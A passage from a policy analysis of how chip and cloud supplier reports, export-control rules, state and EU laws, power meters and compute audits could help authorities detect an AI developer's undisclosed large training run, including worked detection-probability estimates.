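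The proposal would have covered the compute and dates that an authority would want to compare with a developer's declaration, but it left out American customers. Providers would also have had to get much of the information from their customers. Providers can see that someone is using a lot of chips, but Allison and Triolo point out that they would need new procedures to learn how customers train and test their models.

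In April 2024 Allison and Triolo thought complaints from industry and allied governments were unlikely to stop the proposal. But it stalled, and AGORA's copy from March 2025, two months after Trump revoked Biden's order, was still a proposal. The identity checks are based on an older order, which Trump signed in January 2021 after Russian-linked hackers broke into government networks. A future rule could therefore revive the checks more easily than the reports on training.

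The other proposal, from September 2024, covered American companies. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, would have collected quarterly reports from "covered U.S. persons", according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) gives the reporting thresholds. Developers would have reported models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Cluster owners would have reported clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second and exchanged data at 300 gigabits per second or faster. Both would also have reported their plans for the next six months, so BIS could have known about a 90-day run before it began.

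BIS could have compared the two sets of reports and, if a cloud company reported a cluster large enough for a frontier run but no developer declared a run there, asked who was using it. But the 32,500-chip cluster in the example run would have been too small to report, and a developer with its own cluster would have filed both reports itself. BIS stopped taking comments in October 2024 and did not finish the rule before Trump revoked the order behind it. FR Tracker, a website that follows federal regulations, lists the rule only as a proposal.

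California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required operators of large computing clusters to establish the identity and business purpose of any customer using enough computing to train a model the bill covered. They would also have had to assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The rules would have applied to American and foreign customers alike, as in Egan and Heim's scheme. Operators would have had to keep their records for seven years and show them to the state attorney general on request.

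The attorney general would have had to know which operator to ask, so records of a hidden run could have stayed in a provider's files. Still, this was the only one of the three proposals that would have required cloud providers to keep records about American developers. SB 53, which California passed a year later, has no such requirement.

### What foundries report about chip designers

The oldest supplier reports now in force come from foundries, at the top of the supply chain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule requiring them in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025) explains that the rule was needed because Chinese buyers had been ordering chips through intermediaries and shell companies, and a foundry could not easily tell when a customer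 understated a chip's performance.

The rule presumes that any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process is a restricted AI chip. The foundry can ship it without following the restrictions only if the chip's designer is trusted or a trusted company confirms that the finished chip is below a transistor limit, generally 30 billion (an H100 has about 80 billion).

Trusted designers are either "approved" or "authorised". Approved designers have passed a government review, and BIS began with a list of 33. Authorised designers have not yet passed one, but are headquartered in Taiwan or a country BIS considers low-risk, and agree to let the foundry report on them. Every quarter, the foundry sends BIS each authorised designer's name, address and contact, along with the product names, model numbers where known, and quantities of the chips it sold. It also sends a completed questionnaire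 about warning signs, such as a freight company listed as the final destination or a buyer who seems to be overpaying.

These transaction reports resemble the first entry in the chip balance, but they leave out nearly all the chips that matter for a hidden run. Foundries do not have to report transactions with approved designers, and the original list of those designers includes Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Under this rule, TSMC could make a million chips for Nvidia without telling BIS.

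The reports also stop once a designer wins approval. Since April 13, 2026, a designer can count as authorised only if it has applied for approval, and newly authorised designers lose that status 180 days after applying. In effect, new chip companies now report during a probation period. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it may also require reports from approved designers that raise national security or foreign policy concerns. Extending the reports to all approved designers would let an authority count most of the world's AI chips at the source.

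A quarterly report can arrive four months after a sale. Reports on sales from February through April, for example, are due to BIS by May 31. This delay matters less for a foundry than for a cloud provider, because someone still has to build the chips into servers and install them before a developer can train on them.

### The limit on renting chips to Chinese companies

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not legally buy. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and how the Chinese company Tencent agreed a $1.2 billion deal for access to 15,000 chips from a Japanese provider. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final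 Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The licence rule for overseas data centres, mentioned in the previous section, changed this on November 19. The rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers public comments. Its text uses "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence". Suppliers need the licence if they know a data centre gives restricted companies access to a large amount of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

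The limit is 12 million *aggregate TPP*, which is the combined total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips in a group. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Its TPP is the same in 8-bit arithmetic, because the chip works twice as fast on numbers half as long. The limit therefore equals about 750 H100s. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would total about three times the limit even if each were no faster than an H100.

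At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 750 H100s would need about 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. A developer that stayed within the limit at one provider could not finish training a frontier model before it was out of date. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit notably low and says an earlier Biden rule, never enforced, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. A low limit helps detect hidden runs because it makes it much harder to split an order to stay within the limit.

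The rule also addresses divided orders by counting *linked data centres* together. These are sites whose network connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as if they were one facility. A provider therefore cannot put 700 chips in each of three connected buildings and count them separately.

A customer could still try to rent the chips for the example run from unconnected providers, but it would need more than 40 of them. A more practical way around the limit may be to rent through several companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds the rule unclear on whether a provider must add together the access it gives to separate restricted customers. If it doesn't have to, three Chinese companies with the same owner could each rent 700 H100s in one building.

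### Customer checks and the presumption of knowledge

A server maker that receives an order for 2,000 H100s from a data centre in Japan must ask how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. The rule covers "any direct or indirect ownership or control", which is stricter than the 25% ownership threshold in Egan and Heim's scheme. If the answers are satisfactory and no restricted company uses the data centre, the server maker can ship without a licence under this part of the rule.

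If the data centre refuses to answer or cannot, the server maker has a warning sign to resolve. If it ships the chips without resolving that, the rule presumes it knew they would serve a restricted company, so it gains little by not asking.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a customer from an unrestricted country also counts if it trains or helps train models for a restricted company, or supplies models to one. A data centre may therefore have to ask its customers about their own customers. That should help against shell companies and resellers, although the reliability of the answers depends on the records behind them.

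The duties continue after the sale. When a sale needs no licence, the supplier must still warn the buyer that a later change of use may require one (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). If the Japanese data centre later rents 1,000 of its H100s to a Chinese company, whoever operates the machines needs a licence, even if another company imported them.

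According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), suppliers must obtain sufficient information and be able to provide it. They do not have to send BIS a regular list of customers. The information is about ties to restricted countries, so a company secretly controlled by an American developer could pass every check. An investigator who already suspected the developer might find its name in the supplier's files, but the rule gives no one else a reason to search them.

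### What reaches the government

BIS will learn about many existing Chinese customers through licence applications. Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies must obtain a licence by February 17, 2027, to continue. An operator whose application is still pending on that date must stop the service or risk losing access to American chips.

The rule does not define "significant volume" for these operators. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it may be reasonable to assume the term means more than 12 million TPP. If operators comply, their applications will give BIS something close to a register of Chinese companies' large rentals outside China. BIS would have no equivalent for American companies.

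A restricted company can rent chips above the limit without a licence if it uses them only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content, and if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify. A supplier that cannot inspect its customer's jobs may have to rely on what the customer says it is training.

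BIS may also receive reports about past remote access. It now says that suppliers have always needed a licence if a restricted company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and that companies that broke this requirement should disclose it themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such statements about earlier arrangements significant but contestable. Companies that disagree with BIS have little reason to disclose those arrangements.

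The reports most useful for finding an American developer's chips come from a separate part of the rule. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them. They do not need one if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but they must then report the shipment. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the contents of these monthly reports:

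- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, stock number and export classification
- its TPP
- the quantity and the date.

Each report is due on the first business day of the following month. If a supplier ships 32,500 chips to Malaysia on December 2, BIS should know by January 4, probably before the buyer has finished installing them. The report names the ultimate parent, so buying through an unfamiliar local subsidiary would not hide the developer, provided the supplier reports accurately.

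### Whether BIS has the authority

A court could still overturn parts of the rule. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has clear authority over remote access services, as opposed to chip exports. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expand its powers over cloud computing. Congress has not passed it, and opponents could argue that BIS would not have needed the bill if it already had those powers.

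Tan, writing six months before the rule, took a more favourable view of part of this question, saying that BIS could restrict computing in foreign data centres by attaching conditions to chip export licences. The monthly reports are a condition on sending chips abroad, so they are probably easier to defend in court than the duty on an operator that changes customers years after importing its machines. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and may change the rule, but companies must follow it in the meantime.

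### How an American developer could avoid these reports

An American developer could hide the example run most easily at home. If it bought or rented 32,500 chips in Virginia, the November rule would not apply, because it is an export control. As Tan explains, BIS does not govern sales to companies operating in the United States, even if they have foreign parents. This gap is large because most of the world's AI chips are in the United States.

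The developer could also rent chips from a data centre in Japan. The supplier would ask the data centre about restricted customers, find none and send the chips without filing a monthly report. Customs records would show the data centre as the recipient, not the developer.

In Malaysia, the result would depend on who owned the machines. If the developer's own subsidiary bought the chips, the supplier would have to name the developer in a monthly report. If an American cloud company bought them, the supplier would name that company, and the developer only if it knew the developer was an additional end user. A Malaysian cloud company would probably need a licence for new chips, and BIS could ask about its customers before granting one. There might be no report for chips that reached Malaysia before November 19.

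Even the most informative of these reports would show only that a developer had chips in Malaysia, not how it was using them. BIS would also have to notice the discrepancy, but it collects the reports to find smugglers rather than to check American developers' declarations.

### Bills in Congress and a plan in Malaysia

The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to cloud computing inside the United States, but only for foreign customers. It would change the legal definition of an export to include remote access, so BIS could require American cloud providers to verify their buyers and end users, and penalise providers that did not. The House has passed versions of the bill twice, and the current version will lapse on January 3 unless the Senate acts.

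This would close a gap that the November rule may widen. A Chinese company that can no longer rent freely in Indonesia has more reason to rent in Virginia, where BIS has few ways to stop it. Tan suspects some already do, though he says information is limited and Chinese companies probably prefer other countries because American agencies can watch them more easily in the United States.

The Chip Security Act, the bill on tracking chips' locations, would not expose an undisclosed training run in the United States. A chipmaker would have nothing to report about a chip that stays in the American data centre where its owner installed it, whatever the owner trained on it.

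Malaysia plans to require disclosure of chip imports and power use, which would be more useful together than apart. A site that had imported 32,500 H100-class chips should draw more than 30 megawatts when they are all running. If it reported only 5 megawatts, most of the chips would be idle or elsewhere. An authority could use these disclosures to find missing hardware and large unexplained clusters, including any that American developers use. The disclosures would identify the site, but the authority would still need the operator's records to find out who was renting it.

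### Nothing to match developers' disclosures against

Laws that require developers to disclose their models cover domestic developers but give the authorities no supplier reports to check the disclosures against. California's SB 53, for example, applies above 10^26 FLOP, but only the developer has to calculate the total. If a developer used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP but calculated 0.9 × 10^26, no cloud provider would have to send California a bill or a count of chip-hours that might show the error.

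New York's RAISE Act likewise relies on developers to register and file their own documents. The audits Illinois will require could bring in suppliers' records indirectly, because an auditor could ask to see a developer's cloud contracts. But an audit starts with a company the state already knows it should regulate, so it would not find a start-up that never came forward.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a declaration that could be matched against supplier reports. It gives developers two weeks to notify the European Commission of a model that meets its training-compute threshold. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if it discovers one that the developer did not report. But the Act does not require cloud providers to report customers that approach the threshold, so the Commission would have to learn of the model another way, such as from a whistleblower,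 a press report or the developer's own publications.

For many models, the missing records would also be outside the EU. An American developer may train a model on rented chips in Texas and then sell it in Germany. The Commission would receive the developer's declaration, but the cloud provider would hold the record that could contradict it. The provider would have no duty to report that record to the Commission or the US government.

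Suppliers that ship chips to Malaysia must already file monthly export reports, which name the buyer's ultimate parent and state the chips' performance and quantity within weeks of the shipment. Reports on cloud providers' domestic rentals could be similarly simple, with the same items plus the customer's chip-hours and dates of use. Congress or a state legislature would have to require these reports, because export law does not cover domestic rentals.

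The table compares the rules and proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule or proposal | Who reports, and about whom | Trigger | Recipient | Status | Would it expose a domestic developer's undisclosed run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud proposal, January 2024 | Cloud providers, about foreign customers | Training a large AI model | Commerce Department | Not enacted | No |
| Developer and cluster proposal, September 2024 | Developers and cluster owners, about themselves | 10^26 FLOP, or a cluster of 10^20 operations per second | BIS | Never final | Possibly, if another company owned the cluster |
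| California SB 1047 | Cluster operators, about large customers of any nationality | A request for records | State attorney general | Vetoed in 2024 | Possibly, if the attorney general asked the right operator |
| Foundry rule | Foundries, about authorised chip designers | Sales of advanced chips, reported quarterly | BIS | In force | No |
| Remote access rule: licences | Chip suppliers and foreign data centres, about restricted companies | More than 12 million aggregate TPP | BIS | In force; existing services need a licence by February 17, 2027 | No |
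| Remote access rule: monthly reports | Chip suppliers, about American-headquartered recipients in five countries | Each shipment of advanced chips | BIS | In force | It could reveal the chips but not the run |
| Remote access bill | Cloud providers would check foreign customers | BIS would decide | BIS | Passed by the House only | No |
| Chip Security Act | Chipmakers, about exported chips | Suspected diversion | US government | Not yet passed | No |
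| California SB 53 | Developers, about themselves | 10^26 FLOP | The public and state authorities | In force | Only if the developer discloses it |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Developers, about themselves | 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | In force | Only if the Act applies and the developer discloses it |

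## How much supplier reports add to the chance of detection

No American law yet requires suppliers to report their large domestic customers. If one did, several steps would still have to follow each report before it led to a penalty, and some hidden runs would escape at every step. The more runs escape, the less the reports raise the detection probability, p.

### From a report to a proven violation

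The table follows 100 hidden runs by developers that rent chips and declare no large-scale computing. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Why some runs escape | Runs left |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier reports the rental | The report is missing or false | 95 |
| The authority links the customer to a developer | The records do not show the real owner | 90 |
| Matching shows a discrepancy | The use looks ordinary | 80 |
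| Investigators take up the case | There are more discrepancies than staff can handle | 37 |
| The authority proves a violation | The evidence is ambiguous | 26 |

An inquiry would probably begin with a letter asking the buyer to explain the discrepancy. Most explanations will be ordinary. For example, the buyer may have sublet half the chips, or may need more computing to serve users because its app has become popular. A developer hiding a run can give the same answers, so investigators have to check them against records the buyer does not control, such as the provider's account of which chips exchanged data and when. When Ecuador's tax authority asked firms for corrections that it lacked the resources to check, it collected about 1% of the tax it might have.

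Proving that a developer hid a training run is harder still, because a provider may be able to show that 30,000 chips worked together for three months but not what they computed. The buyer's own logs would show that, but the buyer may refuse to hand them over. Baker and colleagues note that an authority could presume a violation when a buyer refuses, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or that the rules could make refusal itself a violation. The penalty for refusing would have to be close to the penalty for hiding a run, because a guilty developer will refuse if refusing costs $1 million and discovery costs $1 billion.

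### More suspects than investigators

The biggest loss in the table, from 80 runs to 37, comes from false alarms. Suppose 400 companies buy or rent enough computing to appear in the reports, and two of them are hiding a run. Matching would flag each of the two with 80% probability and each of the other companies with 5% probability. On average, it would flag 1.6 companies that are hiding a run and 19.9 that aren't, so only about 7% of the flags would be correct.

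If the authority can investigate ten of the flagged companies and picks them at random, the chance that it investigates a particular hider is

0.8 × 10 / 21.5 = 37%

The chance of reaching at least one of the two hiders is about 60%, but a developer deciding whether to hide a run cares about its own chance of being investigated. Without any reports, ten random investigations among the 400 companies would have only a 2.5% chance of reaching a given hider. Matching therefore makes each investigation about 15 times as likely to reach that hider, even though 93% of the flags are wrong.

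A 37% chance of detection is just above the 35% break-even probability in the earlier example. But the 37% figure assumes that every investigation of a developer hiding a training run ends in proof. If only 70% do, the chance falls to 26%, which is too low to deter the developer.

Enough staff for 20 investigations instead of ten would double the chance of investigating a particular hider, to 74%. Halving the false-alarm rate to 2.5% would raise it to 69%. More sensitive matching that flags 95% of hiders instead of 80% would raise it only to 44%, because most of the extra companies flagged would wait in the same queue. An authority short of staff should therefore reduce false alarms before it tries to flag more hiders.

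Random selection is a pessimistic assumption, since investigators would presumably start with the largest and strangest discrepancies. But if ten of the 400 companies hid a run, each would face a 29% chance of investigation instead of 37%, because the same ten investigations would have to cover more discrepancies.

The 80% rate is also far too high for a developer like OpenAI, whose declared fleet would be much larger than the one used for the example run. If a hidden run made OpenAI no more likely to be flagged than an honest company, its chance of being investigated would be 2.5%, the same as if the authority chose companies at random.

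### What banks' suspicious-activity reports suggest

Besides cash reports, US banks must send *suspicious-activity reports* about transactions they suspect are criminal. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the early 2010s in which one such report exposed an international bribery scheme and led to several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million. But one success doesn't show how useful the average report is, and the low use of banks' cash reports suggests that investigators already receive far more than they can read.

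High fines for failing to report can make reports less informative. The economist Előd Takáts modelled banks that face a fine if they fail to report money laundering. In his model, when the fine is too high, banks also report transactions that are barely suspicious.

The same could happen with cloud providers. Suppose reporting a customer costs a provider $100,000 in staff time and goodwill, and the provider pays a fine for not reporting a customer that turns out to be hiding a run. If the fine is $1 million, the provider saves money by reporting only customers it thinks are at least 10% likely to be hiding one. If the fine is $25 million, the cut-off falls to 0.4%. In the example, two companies in 400, or 0.5%, are hiding a run, so a provider that could not tell which customers were more likely to be hiding one would report all of them. The authority would then have to choose ten companies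 out of 400, as it would without reports.

Suppliers also need a strong reason not to lie, which seems to call for high fines. A law could avoid the conflict by asking suppliers for facts, such as the customer's name, the number of chips and the dates, and punishing false answers severely. It could let the authority judge which customers are suspicious, or at least keep penalties modest for suppliers that honestly misjudge a customer.

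### Combining supplier reports with other evidence

Even without supplier reports, an authority might hear of a hidden run from an employee, a journalist or an intelligence agency. Suppose these other sources together find and prove 20% of hidden runs. If they succeed or fail independently of the supplier reports, the combined chance is

1 − (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.37) = 50%

With a $1 billion penalty, supplier reports would then raise the developer's expected loss from $200 million to about $500 million. The developer in the example gains $350 million from hiding the run, after subtracting concealment costs, so the reports would deter it from hiding the run.

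Detection methods are unlikely to be fully independent, because some runs are easier to find by any method. A run that occupies a large site and employs hundreds of people creates more invoices, heat and gossip than a smaller run with a loyal staff. The table shows how much this correlation affects the chance of detection.

| Share of the other sources' finds that supplier reports would also catch | Combined chance if every investigation of a hider succeeds | Combined chance if 70% succeed |
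|---|---|---|
| The same as for any hidden run (independent) | 50% | 41% |
| Two-thirds | 44% | 33% |
| All | 37% | 26% |

If investigators are good, the combined chance of detection stays above the 35% break-even point, however much supplier reports overlap with the other sources. If investigators succeed 70% of the time, the chance falls below that point if supplier reports would also have caught two-thirds of what the other sources find. For OpenAI, or another developer with a similarly large fleet of chips, supplier reports would raise the chance only from 20% to about 22%.

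An authority can improve its chance of investigating a hider by using a second source to shorten its list of suspects. Suppose another check clears half of the innocent companies that matching flagged and keeps 90% of the hiders on the list. The list shrinks from 21.5 companies to 11.4, and the chance of investigating a particular hider rises from 37% to 63%. The second check can help even if it can't find a hidden run by itself, as long as its errors differ from those in the suppliers' records.

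### What satellites, meters and people can add

Supplier records are better than satellite images for identifying who owns chips, but worse for locating large sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compared the coverage of two catalogues by Epoch AI. One traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. The other, which combined satellite images with permits and company documents, gave locations for 15% of the chips, but it covered only very large sites.

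Satellite images reveal data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers or chillers look unusual for a building of that size. A site a tenth as large has cooling equipment similar to that of hospitals and hotels. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may be able to see more.

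*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. At that rate, the 32,500 chips in the example run would need about 42 megawatts, which a satellite could easily detect if the site held nothing else. The slower version on 5,400 chips would need only 7 megawatts.

Finding a data centre also doesn't show that anyone is using it to break the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and nearly all of them must have lawful uses. An American developer would have little reason to hide a building, since it can rent space in a known one. Satellites would help most against a foreign government with an undeclared site, but Koopmanschap and Barten think that even then nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner tries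 to hide them.

**Power meters.** A meter at a known data centre can help show whether its chips are training a model, which sales records don't reveal. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in the same cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote software that tracks this cycle as its speed changes, using at least two readings a second from a meter on the building's supply.

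The software recognised at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Five minutes was often not enough when the operator used the most effective of eight kinds of disguise. With a full day of readings, the software caught at least 87% of these disguised runs, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93% to 267%. If the same increase applied to a run with a $198 million rental bill, even the lower figure would add $184 million to k, the cost of concealment, and reduce the break-even probability from 0.35 to 0.17. The higher figure would add more than the $400 million the developer hoped to gain.

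These are the most encouraging results for any of the other sources, but they come from simulated power readings, not a real data centre. Other machinery whose power use has a similar rhythm can cause false detections, and a meter cannot show whether the training was declared. Someone would also have to install the meter and keep it out of the operator's control. A cloud provider or landlord might do that for a tenant's machines, but at a developer's own site it would require the developer's permission or a law that removes the need for permission.

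Whistleblowers are especially useful for turning a discrepancy into proof, because an employee can explain what a run was for and who decided to hide it, which an invoice can't. They can also receive large rewards. Wasil and colleagues describe three people who shared $83 million after exposing misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch, which paid $415 million to settle the case. Wasil and colleagues also suggest that inspectors interview staff regularly, because some employees may be unable to contact an authority.

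Fear of dismissal can keep employees quiet. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside safety evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this and says all three broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, an authority could not count on OpenAI's staff to come forward if many of them believe the dismissed employees.

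Intelligence agencies could use intercepted messages and human sources to discover a foreign project without that country's cooperation. Baker and colleagues warn that intelligence gathering is more adversarial than other methods and that its results are harder for outsiders to check. Such evidence would probably add little to a case against an American company, because agencies are reluctant to reveal in court how they learned something.

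Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: three technical ways of monitoring the chips, plus whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence. They think any one layer, if complete, could verify compliance by itself, though the technical ones are not ready. They treat satellite images only as a supplement. Supplier reports are not one of the six layers, which is consistent with suppliers' limited knowledge of what their chips are used for.

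### How soon an authority would notice

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long a company's hidden run would last before an authority found it. A rough timetable shows how tight a 90-day run would be. Assume that providers report at the end of each month, as chip exporters to Malaysia now do, and that the run starts on the first day of a month:

- Day 31: the provider's report arrives.
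- Day 38: the authority has compared it with developers' declarations and writes to the buyer.
- Day 52: the buyer answers.
- Day 82: the provider has handed over its detailed records, and the authority can order the run to stop.

By then the developer has finished 91% of the training and probably has a usable model. A two-week wait in a queue would give the run time to finish. If the provider instead reported the order two weeks before the chips became available, the authority would reach the same point on day 37, with 41% of the run complete. Reporting earlier would add little burden, since a provider has to reserve this many chips well in advance.

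The published estimates cover how much computing a government could hide, but not for how long. *Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, partly from the customer records of Nvidia and TSMC. The remaining 1.5% of today's stock would be 300,000 H100-equivalents, about nine times what the example run needs.

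A reader commenting on the project's follow-up post to *Plan A* quotes a range for China's share of that remainder. The range is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, which China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence if it began diverting chips a year before the agreement. The post says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. These figures assume a determined state with a year's head start, so they are a poor guide to what a company in California could hide from its own government.

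### Audited compute disclosures

In November 2026, researchers at the AI Futures Project proposed a way to monitor the developers that supplier reports cover worst (Lifland, 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). AI companies would regularly report how they divide their computing among purposes such as research and serving customers, and outside auditors would check the reports. The proposal aims to make it possible to slow AI development by limiting how much computing goes into research, but the same records could also expose an undeclared training run.

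Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the procedure:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the dates and who ran it. For research jobs it also records the code and data.
2. It converts the chip-hours to a common unit, estimates how many chips stood idle, and sorts the jobs into those that improve its models' abilities and those that do not. AI systems and employees share the sorting.
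3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and descriptions of some randomly chosen projects.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen give an example in which a company discloses that it spends 64% of its computing on research to make its models more capable and 19% on serving customers, with 7% idle. They would at first make this disclosure part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, where a false disclosure would risk a fine of at most $1 million. They would later move it somewhere with real liability, such as the company's financial statements.

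According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm both that the computing it can see follows the published division and that the company has no other computing. A company could pass a perfect audit of its known data centres while training a secret model elsewhere. Supplier reports help with the second check because they give the auditor a total that does not come from the company. If a developer shows its auditor 1.70 million H100-equivalents and its suppliers report 1.75 million, the auditor knows to ask about the other 50,000.

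The suppliers' total would need to be very accurate, because an error of 1% would leave 17,000 H100-equivalents in doubt, about half of what the example run needs.

The audit has a larger margin of error. Dean and Larsen think their basic procedure would fail if a company tried to get around a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of all computing, the error for a company with 1.7 million H100-equivalents would be about 100,000 of them, enough for three example runs at once. That may be tolerable when the goal is to cut research from, say, 64% of computing to 20%, but it is too large an error to rule out one hidden run of 10^26 FLOP.

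The estimated error may even be too large for some of the group's own plans. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested requiring companies to spend at least 70% of their computing on serving customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, which is less than the estimated error.

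Auditors would need what Lifland and colleagues call "extensive internal access", which no law yet gives them. The large American developers have accepted the idea of outside evaluators, but CNBC reported in October that the developers had not settled who would pay the evaluators, how much the evaluators could see, or whom they would report to. An auditor that depends on a developer for fees and access has much the same conflict of interest as a supplier that depends on the developer for sales.

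A voluntary audit also covers only the companies that agree to one. Supplier reports could reveal a new company that had rented 30,000 chips and never contacted an auditor.

### Questions that only the developer's records can settle

Suppose providers report that a developer rented 33,000 H100s for 90 days, and the developer says it used them for a single 16-bit run that stayed below the 10^26 FLOP threshold. The developer is telling the truth if utilisation was 35%, which puts the run at 0.89 × 10^26 FLOP, but it broke the law if utilisation was 40%, which puts the run at 1.02 × 10^26. A provider that rents out bare machines may have no readings precise enough to distinguish 35% from 40%. An inspector could find the utilisation from the developer's training logs, if there were a way to check that the logs were genuine.

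Chip-hours also don't show how many models the developer trained or whether it began training any of them with another provider. Those facts determine whether the law required a declaration. This information is in the developer's code, saved models and internal messages, and its engineers can also provide it.

Supplier reports can keep that access narrow. An inspector who knows the provider, the cluster and the dates can ask for the logs of 33,000 chips over 90 days instead of the logs of everything the developer ran that year. The developer then has to expose less confidential work and has a weaker excuse for refusing.
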